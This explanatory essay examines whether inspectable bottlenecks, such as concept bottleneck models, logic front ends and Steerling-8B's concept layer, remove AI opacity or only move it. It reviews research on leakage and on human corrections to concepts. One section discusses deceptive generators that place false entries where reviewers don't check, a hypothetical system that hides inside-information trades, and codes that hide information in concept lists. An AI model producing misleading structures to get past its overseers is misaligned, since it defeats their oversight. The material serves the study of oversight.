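# Does routing AI decisions through inspectable bottlenecks remove opacity or relocate it?

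## What an inspectable bottleneck is, and what it can leave hidden

An inspectable bottleneck is a point in an AI system that every decision must pass through in a form people can read. This form may be a short list of named facts, a computer program, a set of logical formulas, a mathematical proof or a written plan. An ordinary neural network has no such point. It turns an input into an output through a very large number of arithmetic operations on unlabeled numbers, so anyone who wants to know why it refused a loan has to reconstruct the reason with separate tools. Designers add a bottleneck so that people can read at least part of the reason as the system runs. Critics answer that a neural network still produces the readable part, so the opacity has only moved from the step that makes the decision to the step that produces what people read.

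### The parts of the pipeline

These systems share one layout. A generator, usually a neural network, turns an input such as a photograph, a question or a loan application into a readable structure. An executor then turns that structure into an output, such as a label, an answer or a payment. People can study the executor in full. It may be a weighted sum, a program interpreter, a logic solver or a proof checker. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of methods for writing programs automatically, describes the same layout as a neural front end joined to a symbolic back end. It places most systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules in this class.

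Execution is faithful when the output follows from the structure alone, by the rules the reader already has. This is a stronger property than having a good explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the decision. If a model decides first and writes its justification afterwards, the justification can be very plausible but may not be faithful. With a bottleneck, the executor computes the decision from the structure alone, so for that last step the explanation and the process are the same.

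However, the guarantee covers only the steps from the structure onward. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a question into logic and a solver works out the answer. The paper claims faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct", but the neural network produces that formulation. Jacovi and Goldberg warn more generally that "inherently interpretable" is a claim about a design and must be tested like any other.

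People want these designs mainly because they make it possible to intervene before any harm happens. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that tools which explain a network after it has run come too late to stop a bad output. In Yang's example, a customer-service system handling a refund request exposes the refund amount at a checkpoint, where a person or a program can read it and change it. The later steps depend on that value, so changing it changes what the system pays. If the amount is wrong, the company also knows which step produced the error. Because the executor is ordinary code, the company can add a limit that no output of the network can override, such as no refund above the purchase price.

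Another motive, older and simpler, is that a visible chain of steps lets users spot mistakes and decide for themselves whether the conclusion is justified (*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, 2022).

### A lender with a three-line form

Suppose a lender builds a model that reads a loan application and fills in three yes/no facts: whether the applicant has a stable income (S), whether the applicant's debt is low (D), and whether the applicant has collateral (C), meaning property the lender could claim if the loan went unpaid. A published rule then decides:

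approve if S and (D or C).

Three yes/no facts give eight possible forms, and the rule approves the three that have a stable income and either low debt, collateral, or both. The rule is simple enough for a child to apply by hand, and nothing about the executor is hidden.

Now take an applicant who has had the same salaried job for six years, has little debt and owns no property. The correct form is S yes, D yes, C no, which leads to approval under the rule. But suppose that in the lender's old records, people from this applicant's postcode often had irregular work, and the network has learned to use the postcode when it fills in S. It enters "no stable income", and the published rule, applied exactly, leads to a refusal. The form doesn't show that the postcode caused it.

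The form still changes what the network can do. An opaque model could refuse this applicant and leave no statement to dispute. Here the network cannot cause a refusal while reporting a stable income and low debt, because the rule approves any form with those entries. It would have to report something false about a named fact, and the applicant could use payslips to dispute a false entry about income. The lender can also pull a thousand applications, compare S with the payslips, and sort the mismatches by postcode. An auditor can tell from the form where to look hardest, because one false "no" on S is enough to refuse anybody, while wrongly approving someone who meets none of the three conditions takes two false entries.

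How useful the check is depends on the label. A reviewer can verify "same employer for 24 months" from a document, but whether a freelance musician has a "stable income" is a judgement, so it will be much harder to detect a network that relies on postcode in such cases.

Tests on real applications have found something similar. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open language models 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications. Both versions in a pair had the same income, debt and loan figures, but the neighbourhood data differed. One version kept its original mostly minority or Asian-concentrated area, and the other had a mostly white area of similar relative income in the same metropolitan region. The models had to approve or refuse each application and, if they refused, choose reasons from nine standard codes.

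When Llama-3.1-8B refused both the original and white-area versions of applications from Hispanic areas of New York, it cited collateral for 39.7% of the originals and 25.4% of the white-area versions, although the ratio of loan to property value was identical. A related model tuned for finance cited credit history more often for minority areas in 7 of 15 combinations of state and ethnic group, even though the prompt contained no credit history. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at nearly the same rate, so an audit of decisions alone would have found almost no difference. But it gave the code "Other" to 51.3% of the refused Hispanic-area applications in New York, compared with 7.7% of their white-area versions.

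These tests only partly match the toy lender, because no rule computes the decision from the codes. The codes are reasons offered alongside the decision, so the system has no true bottleneck. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the prompts lacked information real underwriters use, such as credit scores and savings, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood data. Still, the result shows that a network's report on a named, checkable factor can shift with an applicant's neighbourhood. The researchers could measure that shift because the codes were readable.

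### How much can pass through

Another advantage of the three-line form is that it has only eight possible versions, so it carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information per decision. Anything else the network has picked up from the application, such as a surname or the tone of a cover letter, can affect the outcome only by changing one of the three entries.

If the structure is instead a program of 1,000 characters, drawn from the 95 printable ones, each character carries up to log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits, and the whole program up to about 6,570. Most strings of that length are not working programs, so the usable figure is lower, but the program still has plenty of room for a special case that applies to a single customer number. A reader can take in three facts at a glance, but has to work through a thousand characters of code and can miss things in them.

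A low-capacity structure can still be unfair, because postcode bias needs only one bit, and S supplies it. A narrow channel rules out elaborate hidden content, but only if the limit is real. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) shows how easily a designer can lose that limit. These models assign an internal component to each named concept and train it to predict that concept. Nothing in the training stops the component from also encoding other information, in the worst case the entire input. If the lender's form held three 32-bit numbers instead of three yes/no answers, its maximum capacity would be 96 bits, even with the same labels.

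### The relocation claim

The objection that a bottleneck merely moves opacity into the generator has a weaker and a stronger version, and people who argue about it often have different versions in mind.

Hardly anyone denies the weak form of the relocation claim, that some opacity remains in the generator. Yang, who advocates readable checkpoints, says that the designer usually fixes in advance what kinds of value a checkpoint can hold, and that an opaque computation then fills them in. People would have little need for a bottleneck if they could read the generator as easily. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) argues that large pretrained models are now good at recognizing symbols in raw input, and that the open problem, which falls to the generator, is determining which symbols and which program a given task calls for.

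The strong form holds that the risk is no smaller than before. This is true only if a generator that has to work through the structure can do as much damage as an unrestricted model, with as little chance that anyone notices. The toy lender is a counterexample, provided somebody compares the form with the payslips. Without that comparison, the strong form is much more plausible. It may even understate the risk, since a tidy form can make people less watchful. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method for building a small set of readable concepts that reproduces the behaviour of an existing opaque model. Its impact statement warns that if the opaque model relies on a shortcut, a faithful bottleneck may reproduce the shortcut rather than expose it. It also warns that a plausible explanation in terms of concepts can create unwarranted trust.

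The dispute is over the strong form of the claim. General argument will not settle it, because the answer depends on how much information the bottleneck can carry and whether anyone can, and does, check its contents against something outside the system.

### Four things a reader may not know

Someone who has read a structure from top to bottom, and understood it, can still be ignorant in four separate ways.

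An inspectable bottleneck may carry information that its labels don't describe. Almudévar and colleagues describe this problem, called leakage, which first became a practical concern in image classifiers that had to name the features they detected.

The symbols may not mean what they appear to mean. In the lender's case, S might track postcode so closely that "lives in the right area" would be the accurate label. A system can even get every final answer right while assigning its symbols wrongly, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Errors can also enter when a problem is translated from ordinary language. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, note that running a program protects against arithmetic errors but does not guarantee that the model translated the problem into the right program. Similarly, a formal checker can confirm that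 a proof meets its specification, the formal statement of what it is supposed to establish, but not that this statement captures what the question's author meant.

The reader may not know why the generator produced this structure and not another. Many different programs usually satisfy the same specification, so checking that a program satisfies it doesn't explain why the generator chose that program. The generator has far more alternatives to choose from when it produces a long plan than when it produces three yes/no facts. One argument about very capable systems is that the search for powerful plans is dangerous in itself, even when people read each plan before anyone acts on it.

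Finally, the steps that come after the bottleneck may not follow the structure written there. A solver or an interpreter removes this doubt, but many agents that write plans have neither. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had language models write a plan, then gave it to a general-purpose loop that picks one action at a time with the plan in view. On three of their four benchmarks, only 12 to 45% of runs carried out the declared steps in order, depending on the model and benchmark. When the plan itself fixes the executor's control flow, the executor follows that order by construction.

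### Error, hidden optimization and deception

A misleading structure can come about in different ways, and the word "deception" tends to get stretched over all of them.

Honest error is the most mundane case, as when the network misreads a blurred payslip and reports "no stable income". *AI Deception* (2025) describes a model that invents a citation because it has no access to real references, and classes this as an error rather than a strategy. The postcode habit is also an honest error if it is only a bad correlation learned from old records. It is systematic and harmful, but the network didn't learn it because of its effect on the reader.

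Hidden optimization occurs when a generator searches for structures that serve some aim, but the structure it outputs shows neither the search nor the aim. For example, a generator might compare many correct programs and output the one that sends the most business to a particular supplier. The aim can stay hidden without any false statement, because every line of the program does what it appears to do.

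A short structure can be the product of a lot of computation. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose measuring the longest chain of dependent steps that a system can compute between one readable point and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google, they calculate an upper bound of 11,662 such steps per token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model outputs at a time. This bound limits how many dependent steps could happen unseen, but it is not evidence that the model searches for anything. They also note that a readable point is a snapshot of part of the computation and shows much less than the whole algorithm.

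Deception here means producing a structure that leads its reader to a false belief because that belief serves the generator's aim or because training rewarded it. The lender's network would be deceptive if it reported "no stable income" because reviewers accept that reason without scrutiny but would have questioned a refusal based on postcode.

Deception is hard to establish because it depends on why a system made a false report. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, which looks exactly like deceit, but nothing in the mechanism selects the false report for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov therefore compares false reports that would benefit the system with ones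 that would not. If a model falsely denies trades it made but does not falsely confess to trades it never made, that is some evidence that it makes the false reports because they benefit it. A broader definition, which Shkolnikov attributes to Park and colleagues, counts a system as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals. That definition is reasonable for sorting risks, but it leaves open why the system produced the falsehood.

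The difference hardly matters to the refused applicant, because comparing the form with the payslips exposes the false entry whatever caused it. It matters a good deal to the auditor, because it affects where other false entries are likely to be. Misread payslips will cluster where the scans are poor, but if the network produces false entries because they get past reviewers, those entries will cluster in the cases reviewers don't check. Finding no errors in the usual checks would then be weak evidence that the unchecked cases are free of them.

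## A bird classifier that must name the features it sees

In image recognition, a concept bottleneck model works much like the lender's three-line form. It scores a photograph on a fixed list of named features, then picks its answer from those scores alone. Researchers had built face and animal recognizers this way by 2009, but ordinary neural networks, which go straight from pixels to an answer, soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current name and showed that a modern network could use it with little loss of accuracy.

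### Two predictors and three ways to train them

Koh and colleagues' bird test uses 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers, who were not birding experts, had marked each photograph for 312 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The marks were noisy because one worker might call a belly red and another might call it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were marked as having black wings, they marked every crow that way. They kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote and used these as the concepts.

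The generator is a concept predictor, g, a large image network that turns a photograph x into 112 scores, ĉ = g(x). The executor is a label predictor, f, which turns the scores into a species, ŷ = f(ĉ). In the bird model, f is a single linear layer, so anyone could redo its arithmetic, though it would be tedious. For each species, f multiplies every score by a fixed weight and adds up the results, then predicts the species with the highest total.

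Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the pair. In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from photographs while f learns to predict species from the true concept values, so f receives g's scores only when the system is in use. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. Joint training adjusts both together to minimize the species error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets the weight of the concept error. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary network.

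The independent model got the species wrong on 24.0% of test photographs, the sequential model on 24.3% and the joint model on 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. All three bottleneck models got about 3% of the concepts wrong, or roughly four of the 112 for a typical bird. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical features such as bone spurs, the bottleneck models did as well as the ordinary network or slightly better. The joint model's advantage on birds also raises a concern, because joint training lets the network change what the concept scores encode to get the species right.

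### Correcting a concept by hand

The design also lets a person correct the model's score for a single feature, which researchers call an intervention. If the model scores "red wing" highly but a birder can see that the wing is black, the birder changes the score and f recomputes the species. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing the model's scores with the true values from the dataset.

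On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten features cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade, on a scale from 0 to 3. Accuracy on birds also rose substantially, but only after several groups of related features were corrected. The independent model improved most because its label predictor was trained on true feature values. Koh and colleagues point out that these results are optimistic, because they assume that the expert never misidentifies a feature and that every bird matches its species' profile.

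When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with a very low λ, replacing its scores with the true values slightly increased its error. Correcting the scores for bone spurs should not increase the error of a model that uses them as measurements of bone spurs. This model's label predictor may have come to rely on something else in the scores.

### Scores that carry more than their labels

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for this by restricting the knee model to a single concept. If the concept's score carried only information about that concept, the model should do no better than a predictor given the concept's true value. The joint models did far better, with errors of 0.44 to 0.50 across the ten concepts, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the true-value predictor. Joint training had evidently encoded information about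 the arthritis grade in a score labelled as something narrower. Independent and sequential models stayed much closer to the true-value predictor, which suggested that training the concept predictor without the final task would fix the problem.

Sequential training does not fully solve the problem. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept predictor that never saw the final task, which was to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. They chose two concepts that could not help, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. Half of the remaining digits were odd, so a label predictor working from the concepts should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

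The network's "is a 4" score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary it has learned between fours and everything else. Different digits lie at different distances, so the score also carries information about which digit a non-four is. The scores had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' positions along the main direction in which digit images vary, and position along that direction is by itself enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. The label predictor used this extra information, even though the concept predictor had not been trained to help with the task.

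Training favors putting extra information into the concept scores more strongly when a needed concept is missing. In another of their tests, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent yes/no facts were true, but the model had named concepts for only two of the facts. Those two agree half the time, which settles the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third fact, which the named facts give no information about, so the best possible accuracy from the named facts is 75%. Jointly trained models exceeded 90% because their scores for the two named concepts also encoded information about the third fact.

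### Measuring leakage in bits

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y is the correct answer, c is the yes/no value of the concept, and ĉ is the soft score that the network outputs. H measures uncertainty in bits. H(y | c) is the uncertainty left about the answer once someone knows the yes/no value, and H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty left once they also know the score. The difference is how much information the score adds about the answer beyond the yes/no value.

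Suppose a photograph shows one of two equally likely species, and both have a wing bar, a pale stripe across the wing. The true value of "has wing bar" is "yes" for both, so it doesn't help identify the species, and H(y | c) = 1 bit. Now suppose the network always outputs 0.9 for one species and 0.6 for the other. The species can then be identified from the score, so H(y | ĉ, c) = 0 and the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is all the information needed to tell the two species apart. If the network swapped the two scores on one photograph in ten, the remaining uncertainty would be about 0.47 bits and the leakage about 0.53 bits.

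The label predictor in this example still applies its rule exactly, but the reader misunderstands the rule's input. Someone who sees "wing bar: 0.6" will read it as a less certain detection of a wing bar, when in this model the value identifies the species.

The example also shows how a true correction can lower accuracy. Suppose the label predictor picks the 0.9 species whenever the score is above 0.75. A birder looks at a photograph of the 0.6 species, confirms that the bird has a wing bar and raises the score to 1.0, which switches the answer to the wrong species. If the birder does this for every photograph, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though every correction is true.

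The same formula applies to the digit test. The hard values there are always "no", so they leave a full bit of uncertainty about whether a digit is odd or even. An accuracy of 69% is possible only if the scores provide at least 0.11 bits of information about which it is.

Outside toy examples, nobody can compute these quantities exactly. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate them by training one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together, then comparing their performance. In synthetic data, the estimate mostly rose and fell with the amount of leakage they had added, but on the smallest datasets it was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. Such an estimate can also only include patterns that the auditor's classifier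 finds, so it would be close to zero if a network encoded the answer in a way that classifier couldn't detect.

### Penalizing extra information

The same terms describe the gap that Almudévar and colleagues identified in ordinary training. Let X be the photograph, C_j the true value of concept j and Z_j the component assigned to that concept. Training makes Z_j sufficient for working out C_j, but it doesn't make Z_j minimal. A minimal Z_j would contain no other information about X.

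To remedy this, they add a penalty that drives I(Z_j; X | C_j) towards zero, meaning that once the concept's value is known, the component should carry no further information about the photograph. For a yes/no concept, they set a target of +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and penalize the network for the squared distance between its output and the target. They also add random noise to the component, which makes small deviations from the target hard to use. The penalty would pull the two wing-bar scores towards the same number, leaving the label predictor with less and less information for telling the species apart.

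To measure the effect, they left some known factors off the concept list and checked how much the components still revealed about them. The table gives results for the bird photographs and for MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects where the task was to name the object's shape. Leakage here is the percentage of the uncertainty about a left-out factor that the components remove beyond what the listed concepts reveal.

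| Model | Objects: leakage | Objects: accuracy | Birds: leakage | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| With light penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| With medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| With heavy penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |
| Yes/no concepts, predicted in sequence | 28.2% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% |

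The object results show that accurate concepts are not enough reason to trust a bottleneck. Every concept model predicted the listed concepts with 100% accuracy, and the standard concept bottleneck also predicted the shape with 99.9% accuracy. A reader would naturally have assumed that the concepts explained the answer. With the leak closed, shape accuracy fell to 24.9%, so the listed concepts had contributed very little.

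The loss of accuracy is smaller on birds. The heavy penalty lowered species accuracy by about four points and concept accuracy by half a point, while the light penalty caused no measurable loss. But leakage also fell less, from 3.8% to 2.4%, which is within the reported margins of error. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, even the heavy penalty only reduced leakage from 18.5% to 17.6%. Adding the penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the bottleneck prevents leakage, and somebody still has to measure it.

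### Rounding to yes or no

A cruder remedy is to round every score before it reaches the label predictor. Both wing-bar scores become "yes" and the leak disappears. The bottom row of the table describes a model of this kind. Its leakage figures look bad because Almudévar and colleagues measured the components before rounding. The extra information never reaches the label predictor, which is why accuracy on the objects falls to 24.2%.

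*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test of whether a model's answers depend on what its concepts mean. The researchers shuffled the concept labels before training, so that the names no longer matched the images. A model that relies on the meanings should then do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. A model with hard yes/no concepts scored at or near those levels. A "label-free" model, which gets its concepts from a large pretrained model instead of human annotators, stayed almost as accurate as before. Giving that model the correct concept values sharply lowered its accuracy, as in the wing-bar example.

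Rounding also has drawbacks. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that models with hard concepts usually perform less well, and that they can still leak through concepts that are irrelevant to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues had shown how this might happen by inventing meaningless concepts. They cut the space of possible images at random and labelled one side of each cut "yes" and the other "no". With 100 such concepts, a model could tell odd digits from even ones 78.27% of the time using hard values alone, and 92.39% of the time using soft scores. The formula I(y; ĉ | c) would count no leakage in the hard values, because the information is already in c. It measures what a score adds to its concept, not whether the concept means anything to a person.

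A list of 112 yes/no entries also has plenty of room for a hidden message, since identifying one of 200 species takes only log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. A typical bird has about four wrong entries, and there are some 6.2 million ways to choose which four of the 112 are wrong, enough to encode the species many times over if the label predictor had learned the code. Independent training prevents this because the label predictor learns only from true values. A network that did use such a code would also have to give wrong entries for visible features, which a person with the photograph could catch, whereas a leak through soft scores requires no wrong entries.

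### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing leakage entirely would make these models useless for most real work. Real concept lists are incomplete because annotation is expensive and designers can't foresee every feature that a task will need. If the list for an animal classifier leaves out "scales", a strict bottleneck will recognize reptiles poorly, however well it handles everything else. Unless the missing information reaches the label predictor some other way, the model will be inaccurate and nobody will use it.

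Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the extra information covers whatever the concept list misses about the answer. The second, localization, is that the information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that a person changes when correcting that concept. An added training loss encourages both by penalizing the model for wrong answers after the true values have replaced all its concept scores, so the label predictor has to learn to use corrections.

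The main experiment cut the bird list from 112 concepts to 22. A strict bottleneck model, which was trained independently and leaks very little, identified 47.61% of the birds. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled numbers, trained with the added loss, identified 73.31%. The hybrid predicted the named concepts almost as well as the strict model. It improved when given corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 concepts corrected.

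Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the hybrid used its concepts in the same way as the strict model, by comparing the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the strict model shared 4.31 of the five, while two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the added loss, the hybrid shared only 2.01 with the strict model. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that if the strict model counts as interpretable, it is hard to say why the hybrid should not.

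These results refute the blanket claim that leakage ruins interventions, but it is less clear how far they support relying on interventions. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that a model can satisfy localization exactly, and sufficiency to within any chosen margin, and still get worse by any amount when a person corrects a concept. This happens partly because the correction changes the concept but leaves the unlabelled numbers fixed, giving the label predictor a combination that did not occur in training.

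They also tested what happens when people correct only some of the concepts. They trained hybrid models on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and made corrections one at a time in 512 random orders. In models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders, the model's average loss was at some point higher than before any corrections. A new loss that penalizes every harmful step reduced this to 51.4% with almost no change in accuracy. The increases were mostly tiny, so they aren't a reason to stop correcting these models, but a reviewer who corrects three concepts and stops can't assume that the model is now better.

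### What an overseer can infer

Accuracy and responsiveness to corrections are reasonable goals for a bird identification app, but a person overseeing a system needs to be able to infer from the visible concepts why it gave its answer and what it could not have done.

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that someone reading the concepts of a leaky model can't fully reconstruct its reasoning, but replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete list, leaky or not. The reply confuses explaining why the bird is a particular species with explaining why the model gave its answer. The 22 concepts in a strict model don't contain enough information to explain the species, but they do explain the answer, since it depends on nothing else. When the model is wrong, the reader can see which entries led to the mistake. The hybrid is right much more often. On at least a quarter of the test photographs,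 it succeeded where the strict model failed, and for those photographs the named concepts are probably not the whole reason for its answer, or even the main one. The reader can't tell from the list which photographs they are.

The weight comparison doesn't close this gap, because many small weights can together matter more than five large ones. If five concepts contribute 2 points each to a species' total and 500 unlabelled numbers contribute 0.05 each, the concepts supply 10 points and the unlabelled numbers 25, but a list of the top five would show only the concepts.

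A model can respond well to interventions and still be hard to read. In a side experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga took an otherwise opaque network, picked 22 of its internal values, and trained it with the intervention loss but without training it to predict the concepts. The network still became responsive to corrections, so a person could steer it by overwriting the 22 values. But those values were a much poorer guide to the concepts than the hybrid's scores, and the rest of the network remained as opaque as before.

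The difference matters more in lending than in identifying birds. The toy lender's rule could not refuse an applicant whose form showed a stable income and low debt. That guarantee is lost if the form gains a single unlabelled number that the rule takes into account. The network can then fill in every named fact correctly but encode the postcode in the extra number. An applicant refused because of that number will find nothing on the form to dispute. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts raise legitimate concerns about fairness and privacy, but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. They are a general problem, but an overseer would want a bottleneck largely to limit what such shortcuts can do unseen.

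The defence of leakage is therefore a strong argument about how to build accurate models that people can correct, but it offers little support for oversight. An overseer can still learn something from a leaky model. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating the advantage of soft scores over hard ones as a sign that the concept list needs work, and the 26-point gap on the shortened bird list is a strong sign. Ragkousis and Parbhoo also locate the leak. They first build a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions, from the hard concepts alone. Where those questions run out, they let the tree add questions about the soft scores, such as whether a score exceeds some threshold, but only if this improves the answer. A reader can then see which decisions used only the named concepts and which relied on leaked information, and can examine the latter more closely.

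### From pixels to concepts

Even a bottleneck with no leakage leaves the concept predictor opaque. It outputs "black wings" without showing what in the photograph produced that output. Margeloiu and colleagues investigated this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the entire bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg color". This happened with both the independently trained model and the jointly trained one. The researchers caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to these models, so the maps are suggestive at best.

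The way Koh and colleagues prepared the labels is a plausible explanation. They set each species' features by majority vote, so every crow in the training data is labeled as having black wings, even if its wings are out of view. A network could therefore get a perfect concept score by recognizing the species and then filling in that species' standard features. It would be deriving the features from the answer, the reverse of what the bottleneck is meant to do, but the list of concepts would look exactly the same.

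Another of their experiments indicates that the background matters too. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species one kind of background in training and a different kind in the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the species wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. The bottleneck helped because many species share each concept, so concepts were less closely tied to particular backgrounds than species were. But the concept predictors' error rate was about 7%, roughly double their rate on the original photographs. The pasting may account for some of that increase, and the rest suggests that the concept predictors had also learned to use the background.

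A person looking at the photograph can see at a glance whether the bird has black wings, whichever pixels the network used. Identifying a bone spur on a knee X-ray takes a radiologist, and in the dataset that Koh and colleagues used, most of the features had been read by only one radiologist.

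## A language model with a built-in layer of named concepts

The bird classifier could work with 112 concepts because it only had to name birds. A language model may have to continue a lease, a chemistry paper or a joke, so it needs far more. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion adjustable parameters and a list of 33,732 concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built the model and how much the concepts reduce its performance.

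Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Steerling is a diffusion model, which starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in, beginning with the position it predicts with the highest confidence. In both designs, a transformer network computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each position, and an output layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling's concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer. The transformer and the concept module are the generator, the concept values are the structure, and the output layer is the executor.

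### Where the concepts come from

Nobody had a list of human concepts broad enough to label a whole training corpus, so Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to make one. The company split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, tagged each passage with phrases describing features such as its topic, purpose and tone, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. Atlas then grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" were in the same cluster. It dropped some 17,000 clusters that a language model rated as incoherent, had the model write a name and a one-sentence description for each of the others, and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts. The company added a little over a hundred labels for tone, references to demographic groups and alignment-related categories.

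A smaller network then learned to assign the labels to any passage, and Guide Labs ran it over 1.5 trillion tokens of training text. A language model rated the relevance of the concepts from 1 to 5. Concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50, while the smaller network's predictions on new passages averaged 2.94. Steerling therefore learned its concepts from the smaller network's predictions, which imperfectly imitate another neural network's labels.

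A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues had people check both the concepts and their names. Nine annotators reviewed a sample of 100 concepts, seeing only the words most characteristic of the passages filed under each one. They found a recognizable concept in 55% of their responses, a borderline one in 27% and only noise in 17%. Eight annotators then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or lower.

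The Atlas names evidently describe the text filed under them well, at least where that text has a common theme. This doesn't establish that Steerling's internal value for "tenant-landlord law" means tenant-landlord law. To test this, the researchers listed the tokens each learned concept favours most and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, so the match is decent but loose.

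### Three parts of a hidden state

The module splits the hidden state h into three lists of numbers, each as long as h:

h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, comes from the known concepts, the ones with names. A small network gives each of them an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training and keeps the same for every input. The module takes the 32 most active concepts, multiplies each one's embedding by its activation, and adds up the results.

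The second part, u, works the same way but uses the 128 most active of about 101,000 unknown concepts, which are not named in advance. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identifies some of them after training, including one for British spelling and one for typing errors. The third part, the residual, is what remains: ε = h − k − u.

The output layer has a list of weights W for each token, and the token's score is the dot product of h and W, meaning that it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Multiplication distributes over addition, so

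h·W = k·W + u·W + ε·W.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, h = (3, 2), and the model has to continue "My landlord kept the". Two candidates are "deposit", with weights (2, 1), and "book", with weights (1, 2). One known concept and one unknown concept are active.

| Part of the hidden state | Value | Adds to "deposit" | Adds to "book" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: tenancy law, 0.8 × (2.5, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
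| Unknown concept, 0.5 × (1, 3) | (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Residual | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 8 | 7 |

"Deposit" wins 8 to 7. Setting tenancy law to zero and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers "deposit" to 4 and "book" to 5, so "book" wins. A reader can work this out from the table without running the model again, which is an advantage over an ordinary network.

However, the sum would be just as exact if the concept were nonsense. Suppose training had gone badly and the embedding for tenancy law were (0, 2.5). Then k would be (0, 2), the residual would become (2.5, −1.5), and the contributions to "deposit" would be 2, 2.5 and 3.5, which still add up to 8. The sum is always exact because the residual makes up any difference.

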